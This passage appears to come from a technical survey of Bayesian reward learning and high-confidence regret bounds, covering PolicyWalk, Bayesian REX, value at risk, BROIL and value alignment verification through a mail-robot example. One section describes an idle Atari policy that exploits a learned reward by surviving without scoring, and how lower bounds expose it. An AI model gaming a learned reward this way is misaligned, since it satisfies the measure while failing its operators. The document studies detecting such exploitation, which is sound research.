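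The same reasoning can apply to evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet on an obvious shortcut shows no wear, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot can infer that it should too. With spoken instructions, the options are the other things the person could have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating the type of feedback as a choice. An operator who reaches for the off switch has decided not to push or instruct the robot, which suggests that stopping it was more appropriate.

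An evaluator can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, using a different β for each type. Two long choices followed by one switch-off put 97% of the belief on w = 3. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given what the operator wants. If the operator made both long choices for the same temporary reason, such as a wet carpet, multiplying would count that reason twice.

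An evaluator can also choose what to ask. After two long choices, w = 3 is about four times as probable as w = 1, and a third long choice would raise this to about eight. It would be better to ask whether the operator would accept an 8-minute route to avoid the same two squares. If she says yes, w = 3 becomes about 28 times as probable as w = 1, because someone with w = 1 would usually say no. The general method is to ask for the feedback expected to give the most information about the reward. When Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulation, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate.

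### Sampling from the belief

When the candidates don't fit in a table, programs usually sample them with the kind of random walk described earlier, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo. Ramachandran and Amir adapted it to reward functions in an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one step away on a grid of possible values.
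3. Compute the probability of the demonstrations under the proposal and multiply it by the proposal's prior.
4. Divide the result by the same product for the current reward function. If the ratio is at least one, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

Suppose the walk moves among the mail robot's three candidates after one long choice. From w = 3, a proposal to move to w = 1 has a ratio of 0.5/0.982, so the walk accepts it about half the time. From w = 1, it always accepts a proposal to move to w = 3. If it proposes both moves equally often, it spends about twice as long at w = 3 as at w = 1, which matches the belief of 0.61 and 0.31. The total of 0.534 cancels in the ratio, so it never has to be computed. This is the method's main attraction, because the total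 is very hard to compute for a large candidate set.

Step 3 takes the most computation. A demonstration is a list of situations and the action the person took in each. The model scores an action a in situation s by its optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Comparing the chosen action with the alternatives therefore requires finding the best continuation after each of them. The best continuation depends on the reward function, so each proposal requires solving a new planning problem. For the mail robot, this means adding up two routes, while for a video game it can mean training a new player from scratch.

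PolicyWalk reduces the work by keeping the best policy for the current reward function. For a fixed policy, Q-values are linear in the rewards, so they are quick to recompute after a small change. The program then checks whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy recommends. If none does, the old policy is still optimal; otherwise, a few rounds of improvement starting from the old policy are usually enough. This works well for small problems with known rules, but it still requires a planner that can find an exactly optimal policy. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) points out that the proposals cannot easily be run in parallel, because each step of the walk starts where the last one ended.

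Scoring single actions does have the advantage that demonstrations need not be complete. An operator who takes over for two corners and then lets go still provides usable evidence.

A robot that only needs a policy can replace the samples with their average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward function also has the lowest expected regret over the belief. In the mail-robot example, the average w is 1.33 before any feedback, which already favours the long route. The evaluator still has to keep the samples for a certificate.

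### Bayesian REX

The method of Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removes the planning problem by using a different kind of feedback. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, starts from recorded runs and a list of which run is better in each pair. If run j is better than run i, a candidate reward function R gives this preference the probability

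$$\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i)) + \exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}$$

where R(τ) is the total reward that the candidate assigns to run τ. This is the Boltzmann model with two options. The denominator for a demonstration covers everything the person could have done, which is why it calls for a planner. Here it covers only two runs that are already on record, so the program just has to add up their rewards.

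The remaining cost comes from the reward function. When the input is a game screen, the natural choice is a large neural network, and a walk through millions of network weights would be slow. The team therefore trained a network beforehand to compress each screen into 64 numbers. Its training tasks included:

- predicting which action led from one screen to the next
- predicting the next screen
- estimating how far apart in time two screens were
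- reconstructing the original image
- ranking the demonstrations correctly

They then froze every layer of the network except the last. This made the reward a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, and only the 64 weights varied during the walk.

This makes each step very quick to compute. The program adds up the 64 numbers over each demonstration once and stores the totals. To test new weights, it multiplies them by the stored totals and compares the results with the preferences. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs. Each proposal adds a little random noise to the weights and rescales them to length one, and the walk accepts or rejects it as before.

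Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a personal laptop, not counting the time to train the feature network beforehand or a policy on the finished reward. The team estimates that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, because it would have to train a game-playing agent for each proposed reward. Because successive samples are very similar, the team kept only every twentieth one in the main experiments. After discarding the first 5,000 of 200,000 steps, this left 9,750 samples.

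The team tested the method on five Atari games. They withheld the game scores from the method but used them to generate the preferences, so the preferences contained no human errors. For each game, they trained one agent on the average reward function in the belief and another on the most probable one. They compared both agents with T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward function from the same ranked runs, and with GAIL, which imitates demonstrations without using preferences. GAIL received ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the twelve.

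| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Agents trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games and T-REX in three. They could do better than the demonstrations because the preferences indicated what made one run better than another, and an agent could then do more of it. Averaging over the belief made little difference in Breakout but a large one in Enduro, where agents trained on the most probable reward function scored less than a third as much. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the narrower gaps, such as the one with T-REX in Space Invaders, aren't strong evidence.

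Demonstrations are sometimes a better source than preferences. In small grid worlds, where planning takes little compute, the standard method received optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX received random runs ranked by their true reward. With two runs each, the average loss was 0.044 for the standard method and 1.779 for Bayesian REX. This gap is unsurprising because two ranked runs provide only one comparison. With ten runs each, the losses were 0.020 and 0.019. In another test, both methods received only good demonstrations, so Bayesian REX had to create its own comparisons by ranking random runs below them. The standard method was clearly better when there were more than five demonstrations. When both methods received ranked, flawed runs, Bayesian REX was always better.

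Brown and colleagues also used the samples to bound how well a policy performs. They say the bounds depend on good features, a walk that has covered the belief, and accurate preferences. The 64 frozen numbers limit the candidates, as the three colour values did for terrain.

### Later methods

Bayesian REX avoids planning but needs preferences. Later work has looked for ways to avoid it with ordinary demonstrations. ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back takes one step:

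$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. If the best total is −6 from one corner and −5 from the next, the step between them must be worth −1 without discounting. ValueWalk therefore walks through possible Q-values, uses them to compute the probability of the demonstrations, and derives the reward only to look up its prior probability. The calculation is also smooth enough for the program to compute which direction raises the probability, so it can propose larger jumps that still have a good chance of acceptance. ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk but still works poorly when there are many dimensions.

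Variational approximation replaces the walk with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, adjusted until it is as close as possible to the belief. This is much faster, but the simple distribution can be far too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL, a variational method from 2021, on 100 random grid worlds. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of places. One cause is that AVRIL fits a single set of Q-values and ties the reward to it, ignoring the uncertainty about which policy is best. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk to decide which demonstrations to request, after finding the variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable.

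The 2026 paper's own method, QVIRL, fits a distribution over the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. In the same grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. It also learned two Atari games from screen images, using 20 demonstrations of each and no preferences. It averaged 701 points in Space Invaders and 19.7 in Pong, compared with 740 and 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that keeps only one estimate. The Space Invaders score isn't comparable with that of Bayesian REX, which learned from weaker demonstrations.

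The width of the belief matters more for a certificate than the game score does, but there is less evidence about the width. The team could check the intervals in the grid worlds because they knew the true rewards and could run ValueWalk for comparison. The Atari tests measured scores and how well the method predicted the expert's actions, neither of which shows that the width is right. Even in the grid worlds, the approximation was weaker in the unfavourable tail, which heavily affects any bound on regret. The team trained cautious policies to do well on average under the worst tenth of the belief. By this measure, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is optimal, policies based on ValueWalk's samples scored 62 and those based on QVIRL scored 50.

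## Turning the belief into a bound on regret

A policy has one regret under each candidate specification, so a belief over candidates also gives a belief over the policy's regret. The certificate depends only on the upper end of the belief over regret. An evaluator can work this out by hand for the mail robot.

"Always long" scores −6 for every w. If w = 0, the short route would have scored −4, so the regret is 2. If w = 1 the routes tie, and if w = 3 the long route is better, so the regret is zero in both cases. After the operator first chooses the long route, the probability of zero regret is 0.93, which is too low for a 95% certificate of zero regret. After the second such choice it is 0.99, and the certificate holds. The belief still puts 20% on w = 1 and 78% on w = 3, but "always long" is optimal under both.

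More feedback can also invalidate a certificate. If the operator sends the robot over the carpet on the third day, the probability of w = 0 rises to 8% and the certificate for "always long" fails again. "Always short" does not qualify either, because its regret is 4 under w = 3, which still has 11% probability. The evaluator is now surer of w, with 81% on w = 1, but no policy qualifies for a 95% certificate of zero regret.

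The number to compare with the tolerance ε is the value at risk, a term from finance. At level α, it is the smallest amount that the regret stays within with probability at least α:

$$\nu_\alpha = \inf\{z : P(\text{regret} \le z \mid D) \ge \alpha\}$$

For "always long", the 95% value at risk is 2 after one long choice and 0 after two. The certificate holds whenever ν_α is at most ε.

### Sampling, sorting and counting

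With a continuous range of rewards, the evaluator has to estimate the value at risk from samples. Brown and Niekum do this in four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the belief. They use PolicyWalk, altered so that the absolute values of the weights always add up to one.
2. For each sampled reward function, find the best achievable value and subtract the value of the policy under test. This gives N regrets.
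3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest as the bound, where

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil$$

Here 1 − δ is the desired confidence that sampling has not made the bound too low, and z is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the obvious choice would be the 950th smallest regret. But each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk, so the number that do is random. It averages 950, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. The 950th regret is too low whenever 950 or more samples fall below the true value, which happens slightly more than half the time. To cut that risk to 5%, the evaluator moves up by 1.645 standard deviations, or 11.3 places. Subtracting the half,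 which corrects for using a smooth curve in place of whole numbers, gives 960.8, so she reads off the 961st. (An exact count puts the confidence at about 94% for the 961st and 96% for the 962nd. The binomial expression in Trinh and colleagues leads, strictly applied, to the 962nd, but the difference is of no practical importance.)

The two 95% levels, α and 1 − δ, are easy to confuse. α concerns the operator, and only feedback can change how much regret it allows. 1 − δ concerns the computer's sampling, and more computing shrinks the margin it requires. With 100,000 independent samples, the evaluator should read off the 95,113th smallest regret, barely above the 95% point. With fewer than 59, even the largest regret does not give 95% confidence in a 95% value at risk. Successive steps of a random walk are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws.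 If 1,000 steps carry only as much information as 100 independent draws, the evaluator should read off roughly the 990th smallest regret.

Brown and Niekum call the repeated planning in the second step one of their method's main drawbacks. Apart from this planning, the procedure needs only samples, regardless of the type of feedback that produced them. Brown's talk slides, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, list performance bounds from any type of human feedback as a research goal.

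### Grid worlds and a motorway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds of 81 cells. Each cell had one of eight features, and the robot moved in the chosen direction 70% of the time. For each world, they drew the true feature weights at random and generated optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. In one version of the test, they used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to produce the policy so that they could compare their bound with Syed and Schapire's existing guarantee for that algorithm.

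That guarantee is a Hoeffding-style bound, which limits how far the average of a finite sample can differ from the true average. Here the averages are the demonstrator's feature totals. The bound uses no prior over rewards.

| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Share of trials in which it was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
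| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

The Hoeffding-style bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the value at risk reaches with one. The bound is vacuous in all three columns because no policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10. The absolute values of the weights add up to one, so the best and worst cells differ by at most 1 point per step, and the discount of 0.9 limits the total to ten steps' worth.

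The comparison is somewhat unequal, however, because the Hoeffding-style bound has to cover every possible set of weights, including those the demonstrations make very improbable. The value at risk is smaller because it excludes improbable rewards, and it relies on the prior and the feedback model to identify them.

A driving simulation shows why setting them aside can be useful. A car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane motorway and must change lanes to avoid collisions. The team made three policies to rank and one demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random. Their baseline was a worst-case bound, the largest difference between the demonstration and the policy in any feature total.

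| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last, behind the one that hits cars deliberately. The safe policy keeps to the right while the demonstrator used all the lanes, and this difference is larger than any difference in collisions because collisions take up few time steps. The value at risk ranks the three policies correctly because it depends on what the demonstrator did in each situation, and steering around a car is much more probable if collisions are penalized than if only lanes matter.

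The result depends on how reliable the evaluator assumes the demonstrator is. In another test, Brown and Niekum had the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time and varied the confidence parameter c, which plays the role of β in the Boltzmann model. When c was above 1 and at most 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, they were even tighter but often lower than the true regret, because the method treated random actions as deliberate choices and fitted the reward to them. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that other researchers had used for expert demonstrations. An evaluator who sees only the output would mistake the less reliable bound for a better one, because the bound shrinks as c rises.

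### When a robot can stop asking

A robot can use the same calculation to decide when it has enough demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues let it stop once the 95% value at risk of its regret, normalised so that acting at random scores 1, falls to the operator's threshold. They compared this rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it stops when its policy agrees with every held-out demonstration.

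They scored each rule by its F1, which is TP/(TP + ½(FP + FN)). A true positive (TP) is a correct declaration that the demonstrations suffice, a false positive (FP) is a declaration made while regret is still above the threshold, and a false negative (FN) is a failure to declare when regret is already low enough. In a grid world and a driving task, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. In two tasks with continuous situations, landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot around lava, it also kept a high F1 and needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

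In statistical tests, the regret rule had a significantly higher F1 than the convergence rule but not than the validation rule. Its advantage over the validation rule is that it needs fewer demonstrations. In the grid world and driving task, the convergence rule needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, but it was often wrong. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations were alike, even if the policy is poor.

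F1 gives equal weight to a needless request for help and a false declaration of success. For a certificate, the false declaration is much worse, so the false positive rate is more informative. When the team mixed suboptimal demonstrations into the data, this rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. People in the team's user study made suboptimal choices less than 20% of the time on average, although their mistakes may follow a pattern that simulated noise lacks.

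In that study, the participants gave demonstrations one at a time until the robot declared it had enough. They then rated its policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule it had used. The regret threshold was 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid world: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
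| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant in both tasks, but the increases in average ratings were not, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The team suggests that people may have used the scale differently, but with only 11 participants, the increases could also be due to chance. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated operators at the same threshold. The team guesses that this is because people pick informative situations to demonstrate, whereas the simulation picked them at random.

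### Exposing a policy that exploits the reward

Computing regret in a video game would require training a new policy for each sampled reward, so Brown and colleagues' Bayesian REX instead computes a lower bound on the expected return of the policy being evaluated. It runs the policy enough times to measure its average totals on the 64 features, multiplies these by each sampled set of weights, and reports the 5th percentile of the results. The scale of these returns is arbitrary, so they can be used to rank policies but not to tell how close any policy is to the best one.

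The team tested the method on Beam Rider with four players, saved at successive stages of training on the real game score. The bounds ranked them correctly. But the team noticed that better players also survived longer, and suspected the learned reward functions might simply be rewarding survival. To check this, they added a player that does nothing and so keeps the game going until the emulator stops it after almost 100,000 steps.

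The idle player scores zero points in the real game. Its average return under the belief was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained player, so anyone relying on the average would have picked it. However, its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best trained player. Most sampled reward functions apparently gave a small positive reward for each idle step, while some gave a negative one, and these small differences added up over 100,000 steps.

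In Breakout the bound was less helpful at first. There the idle player never releases the ball.

| Breakout player | Real score | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained player | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best of the four trained players | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Idle player | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

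The idle player had a higher bound than the weakest trained player, and the player with the best real score had by far the lowest bound. The best demonstration had scored only 32 and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the demonstrations did not rule out that only the lower rows should be hit. Adding one game by the best-scoring player to the rankings, above all the demonstrations, and one by the idle player, below them all, corrected both bounds.

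A low bound therefore means that the remaining candidates disagree about a policy, either because the policy exploits a flaw or because it is better than anything the operator has shown. Conversely, if every sampled reward function had rewarded survival, the idle player would have received an excellent bound. The team also ranked games played by people, including one who moved and fired convincingly in Beam Rider while trying not to hit anything. This game's bound was lower than those of a good game and a bad game played in earnest, but higher than that of a game in which the player steered into enemy fire. The real scores follow the same order.

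### What the 95% refers to

The probability in the certificate is a credible probability, a share of the evaluator's belief given this operator's feedback. An operator may instead want the coverage, which is how often certificates issued this way turn out to be true.

The two agree on average if the operators really are distributed according to the prior and choose as the feedback model describes. For example, if 1,200 mail-room operators, 400 for each value of w, each choose a route twice, about 6 of those with w = 0 will choose the long route both times, as will about 100 of those with w = 1 and 386 of those with w = 3. The evaluator certifies "always long" as having zero regret for all 492. She is wrong about the 6 with w = 0, or 1.2% of the 492, which is the error rate the belief implies.

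This guarantee does not hold for each operator individually. Suppose the prior had given w = 0 a probability of only 2%. "Always long" would then qualify for a 98% certificate before anyone gave feedback. That certificate would be right 98% of the time when averaged over the prior, but false for every operator who does not mind the carpet.

The average also depends on the prior matching the actual operators. Suppose the evaluator starts from equal priors, but 90% of the operators in one building have w = 0 and the rest are split evenly among the other values. Then 17% of her certificates for "always long" after two long choices are false, even though she calculates a 98.8% probability that each is correct.

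This limits what the simulations can show. Like Trinh and colleagues, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same set that their prior covered. In the main test their demonstrators were also optimal, which is roughly what a c of 100 assumes. Under these conditions, accuracy of at least 95% follows almost mathematically if the random walk has run for long enough and the program has no errors. The result of 0.98 is therefore evidence that the computation works, but not that the premises are true. Only the test with noisy demonstrations broke a premise, because the demonstrator did not fit the method's feedback model, and in that test the bounds often failed at c = 50.

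### Other yardsticks

Regret compares a policy with the best possible one, which may not be the comparison an operator cares about. If a working system already exists, she may only want to know that the new one is better. Trinh and colleagues offer a second stopping rule for this case. It computes the improvement as a share of the old policy's value,

$$\frac{V^{\text{new}} - V^{\text{old}}}{V^{\text{old}}}$$

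and uses a low percentile of this quantity over the belief instead of a high percentile of regret. In their discrete tasks, F1 was 1.00 when the operator demanded an improvement of 20% and 0.95 when she demanded 60%. The drop came from robots that had improved enough but could not yet confirm it.

This measure doesn't require planning for the best policy under each candidate, but it needs positive values with a natural zero. The mail robot's scores are all negative. If w = 3, replacing "always short" with "always long" raises the score from −10 to −6, but the formula gives a change of −40%. Using the plain difference, in minutes, avoids the problem.

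Marklund and colleagues compare a system with not deploying it. They call the value of leaving things alone the baseline value, V∅. Anything below this is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is below it too, so they add a second reference point to measure how bad the harm is. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, drawn independently of the true reward. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

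$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At η = 0, the system is no better than having no system, and at η = 1, it has eliminated all the advantage the situation had over an arbitrary one.

The worked example is a 48 by 48 grid with one attractive spot and one repellent spot, both placed at random. People have already brought the world close to the attractive spot and continue to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to the two spots is equally likely to be near either. A system worth 7 would count as 0.1-catastrophic, and one worth 3.9 as 0.5-catastrophic.

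They chose the orthogonal value over the worst possible one because the usual concern about AI is indifference to what people want, not malice. In the building game Minecraft, a random jumble of blocks contains no city, which is a disaster for a player who has spent years building one, but it is very unlikely to contain the city that player would most detest. They argue informally that every simple distribution is this bad in Minecraft, and the argument depends somewhat on the programming language.

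For the mail robot, assume as before that undelivered mail scores −8, and that without the robot nobody delivers it.

| w | Regret of "always long" | Regret of "always short" | "Always long" minus no robot | "Always short" minus no robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | +2 | −2 |

"Always long" is better than no robot under every candidate, so an evaluator could certify that much before receiving any feedback. Its regret of 2 under w = 0 only means slower mail. But under w = 3, "always short" has a regret of 4 and is worse than no robot, because that operator would rather get no mail than have the robot on her carpet.

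The catastrophe measure does not replace the certificate. V averages over the designer's whole uncertainty, including uncertainty about which policy the design process will produce, and a good average can hide a few candidates under which the system does great damage. An evaluator who wants both kinds of protection can subtract the baseline value under each sampled candidate, sort the differences and read off a low percentile. This requires a forecast of what would happen without the system, which is easy to make for a mail robot but hard for a system that many people come to depend on.

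### Asking better questions

If the bound is above ε, the evaluator can collect more feedback, and some questions are much more useful than others. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute a separate value at risk for each situation the robot might start from. The robot asks for a demonstration from the situation with the highest value at risk, updates its belief and policy, and repeats until they are all below ε. This rule detects a large loss from a rare starting situation, which an average over starting situations could hide.

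High uncertainty does not always create a risk of high regret. In one grid world, every route from the cells on the right crosses a blue cell, so learning how bad blue is would not change what the robot should do there. An earlier method that looks for uncertainty about the best action still asked its second question there. The risk-aware method asked about a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

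The mail robot's evaluator has a similar choice after one long route. The certificate for "always long" fails only because w = 0 still has probability 7%, so a useful question would separate w = 0 from the other two values. The evaluator could ask whether the operator would accept a 5-minute route that avoids the carpet over a 4-minute route across it. Under the current belief, she would say yes with probability 86%, and a yes would lower the probability of w = 0 to 2%, which is enough to secure the certificate. The 8-minute question is good at separating w = 1 from w = 3, but it would secure the certificate with probability only 58%.

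In simulated grid worlds with 48 features, the risk-aware method reduced the loss faster than random questions did. It also works when the robot shows a run and asks the person to mark the good and bad parts. In that setting, an older, information-maximising method gained more information from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, while the risk-aware method took 0.01 seconds. When Trinh and colleagues added risk-aware questions to their stopping rule, the robot needed demonstrations in modestly fewer states (about 13%), with no loss of accuracy and no extra work for the operator.

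If the prior and the feedback model are right, the bound stays valid even when the robot stops asking as soon as the bound passes, because the belief depends on the answers and not on the reason for stopping. If the model is wrong, a robot that keeps asking until the bound passes has more chances to pass by mistake.

### Choosing a more cautious policy

The evaluator can also keep the feedback and change the policy. Brown and Niekum give an example in which one demonstration shows that red cells are worse than white ones but not by how much. Under the most probable reward, red is only slightly worse, so the policy for that reward crosses red cells. Their program changed the policy's action in one cell at a time, always choosing the change that lowered the 99% value at risk the most. The final policy went around the red cells. A search like this favours policies that happen to look good on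 the samples it uses, so the evaluator should compute the final bound from new samples.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) explains why value at risk is a poor target for larger problems. Finding the policy that optimises it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Value at risk also ignores how large the regret is beyond the chosen percentile. After two long choices, "always long" has a 95% value at risk of zero, and would still have it if its regret under w = 0 were 2,000 instead of 2.

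Their alternative is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst 1 − α of the belief. For "always long" after two long choices, the worst 5% consists of 1.2% with a regret of 2 and 3.8% with none, so the average is 0.46. With a regret of 2,000 it would be 463. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

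where ψ is any measure of how well policy π does under reward R, and λ sets the balance between average and tail. At λ = 0 the policy considers only the tail, which can lead to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. A vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford a higher λ than a car that meets an unfamiliar object.

BROIL is practical because a change of variables turns its problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The program chooses the discounted frequency with which the system is in each situation and takes each action, rather than choosing an action for each situation. The expected total reward under each sampled reward function is linear in these frequencies, and the constraints that make them physically possible are linear too. The method needs a finite set of situations and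 known rules for moving between them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the same objective but improves the policy in small steps, which lets it handle a continuous range of situations and unknown rules.

The choice of ψ affects what counts as cautious. For the mail robot after one long choice, with α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the most cautious policy is "always long" if ψ is the score. That policy gets −6 under every candidate. If ψ is the negative of regret, the most cautious policy randomly takes the long route two days in three. Its regret is 1.33 under both w = 0 and w = 3, whereas "always long" can have a regret of 2. The mixture can therefore be certified at ε = 1.5, while "always long" cannot. But the mixture raises the average regret from 0.15 to 0.92, and the robot would still be on the carpet of an operator with w = 3 one day in three. Once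 λ exceeds about 0.46, "always long" is also the better choice when ψ is the negative of regret.

BROIL can also measure regret against the demonstrator instead of the best possible policy. "Always long" then has no regret, because it copies what she did. This measure is sensible if the demonstrations are good, but it gives the robot no credit for recognising that an operator with w = 0 made a mistake.

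*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses robust regret without a belief over candidates. It starts from one estimated reward and minimises the largest regret that could result if that estimate were wrong by up to a fixed distance. The bound covers every reward within that distance and needs no prior, but someone has to choose the distance.

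## Building a short test that any agent can be given

A regret bound applies to one policy, so to check another robot, the evaluator has to run it and repeat the calculation. *Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown and colleagues, instead proposes a test made up of a short list of questions that a person prepares once and can then put to any robot. The test only has to separate robots that are good enough from those that are not, which can take far fewer questions than finding out what reward function a robot has.

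### What the test has to guarantee

A test T for ε-value alignment (regret of at most ε from every state) can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a misaligned robot that passes, and a false negative is an aligned robot that fails. The tester looks for the smallest T such that every policy π in the class she wants to cover satisfies

$$\text{regret} > \varepsilon \text{ from some state} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\pi \text{ passes } T) \le \delta_{\text{fpr}}$$

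$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \text{ from every state} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\pi \text{ fails } T) \le \delta_{\text{fnr}}$$

The limits apply to each policy separately, so the tester needs no prior over the robots it might test. δ_fpr is the chance that a particular misaligned robot passes the test, whereas the remaining 5% in a 95% certificate is uncertainty about the operator. Brown and colleagues initially remove that uncertainty by assuming that the operator can write down her reward function.

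They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward function R′, and that R′ is a weighted sum of the same features as her reward function. Under these assumptions, a few facts about R′ determine what the robot will do everywhere in the environment.

### The aligned reward polytope

Suppose the mail robot's operator weights each minute at −1 and each carpet square at −3. The robot can take the short route (4 minutes, 2 squares), the long route (6 minutes, no squares) or a detour (8 minutes, no squares). The operator wants the long route. If the robot's own weights are m per minute and c per square, the long route beats the short one by 2m − 2c and beats the detour by −2m. Each margin is the difference between the two routes' feature counts, multiplied by the robot's weights.

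A test that checks whether the operator's preferred policy is optimal for the robot, so that neither difference is negative, would accept too many reward functions. Brown and colleagues call the set of reward functions that meet this condition the "consistent reward set".

| Robot's weights (m, c) | Long minus short | Long minus detour | Consistent with "always long"? | Routes the robot might take |
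|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 4 | 2 | Yes | Long |
| (−1, −20) | 38 | 2 | Yes | Long |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Any |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | Yes | Long or short |
| (0, −1) | 2 | 0 | Yes | Long or detour |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 2 | No | Short |

The all-zero reward passes the test, although a robot with that reward could just as well drive over the carpet every day, which would give a regret of 4. The robots with weights (−1, −1) and (0, −1) also pass, but each is indifferent between the long route and a route the operator does not want.

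Requiring both differences to be strictly positive fixes this. The remaining weights satisfy c < m < 0, so the robot dislikes each minute of delay and dislikes each carpet square even more. Brown and colleagues call this region the aligned reward polytope. In general, for each state and each pair of an optimal action a and a suboptimal action b, they compute the feature totals the robot would collect by taking a and then following the operator's best policy, minus the totals for taking b and then following the same policy. Each difference is one row of a matrix Δ, and a robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive. They prove that every optimal policy of such a robot is also optimal for the operator.

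Most rows are usually unnecessary. If the mail robot had a fourth route that took 9 minutes and crossed one square, the new condition would be −3m − c > 0, which already follows from the other two. A linear program finds such rows by removing each condition in turn and checking whether the others imply it.

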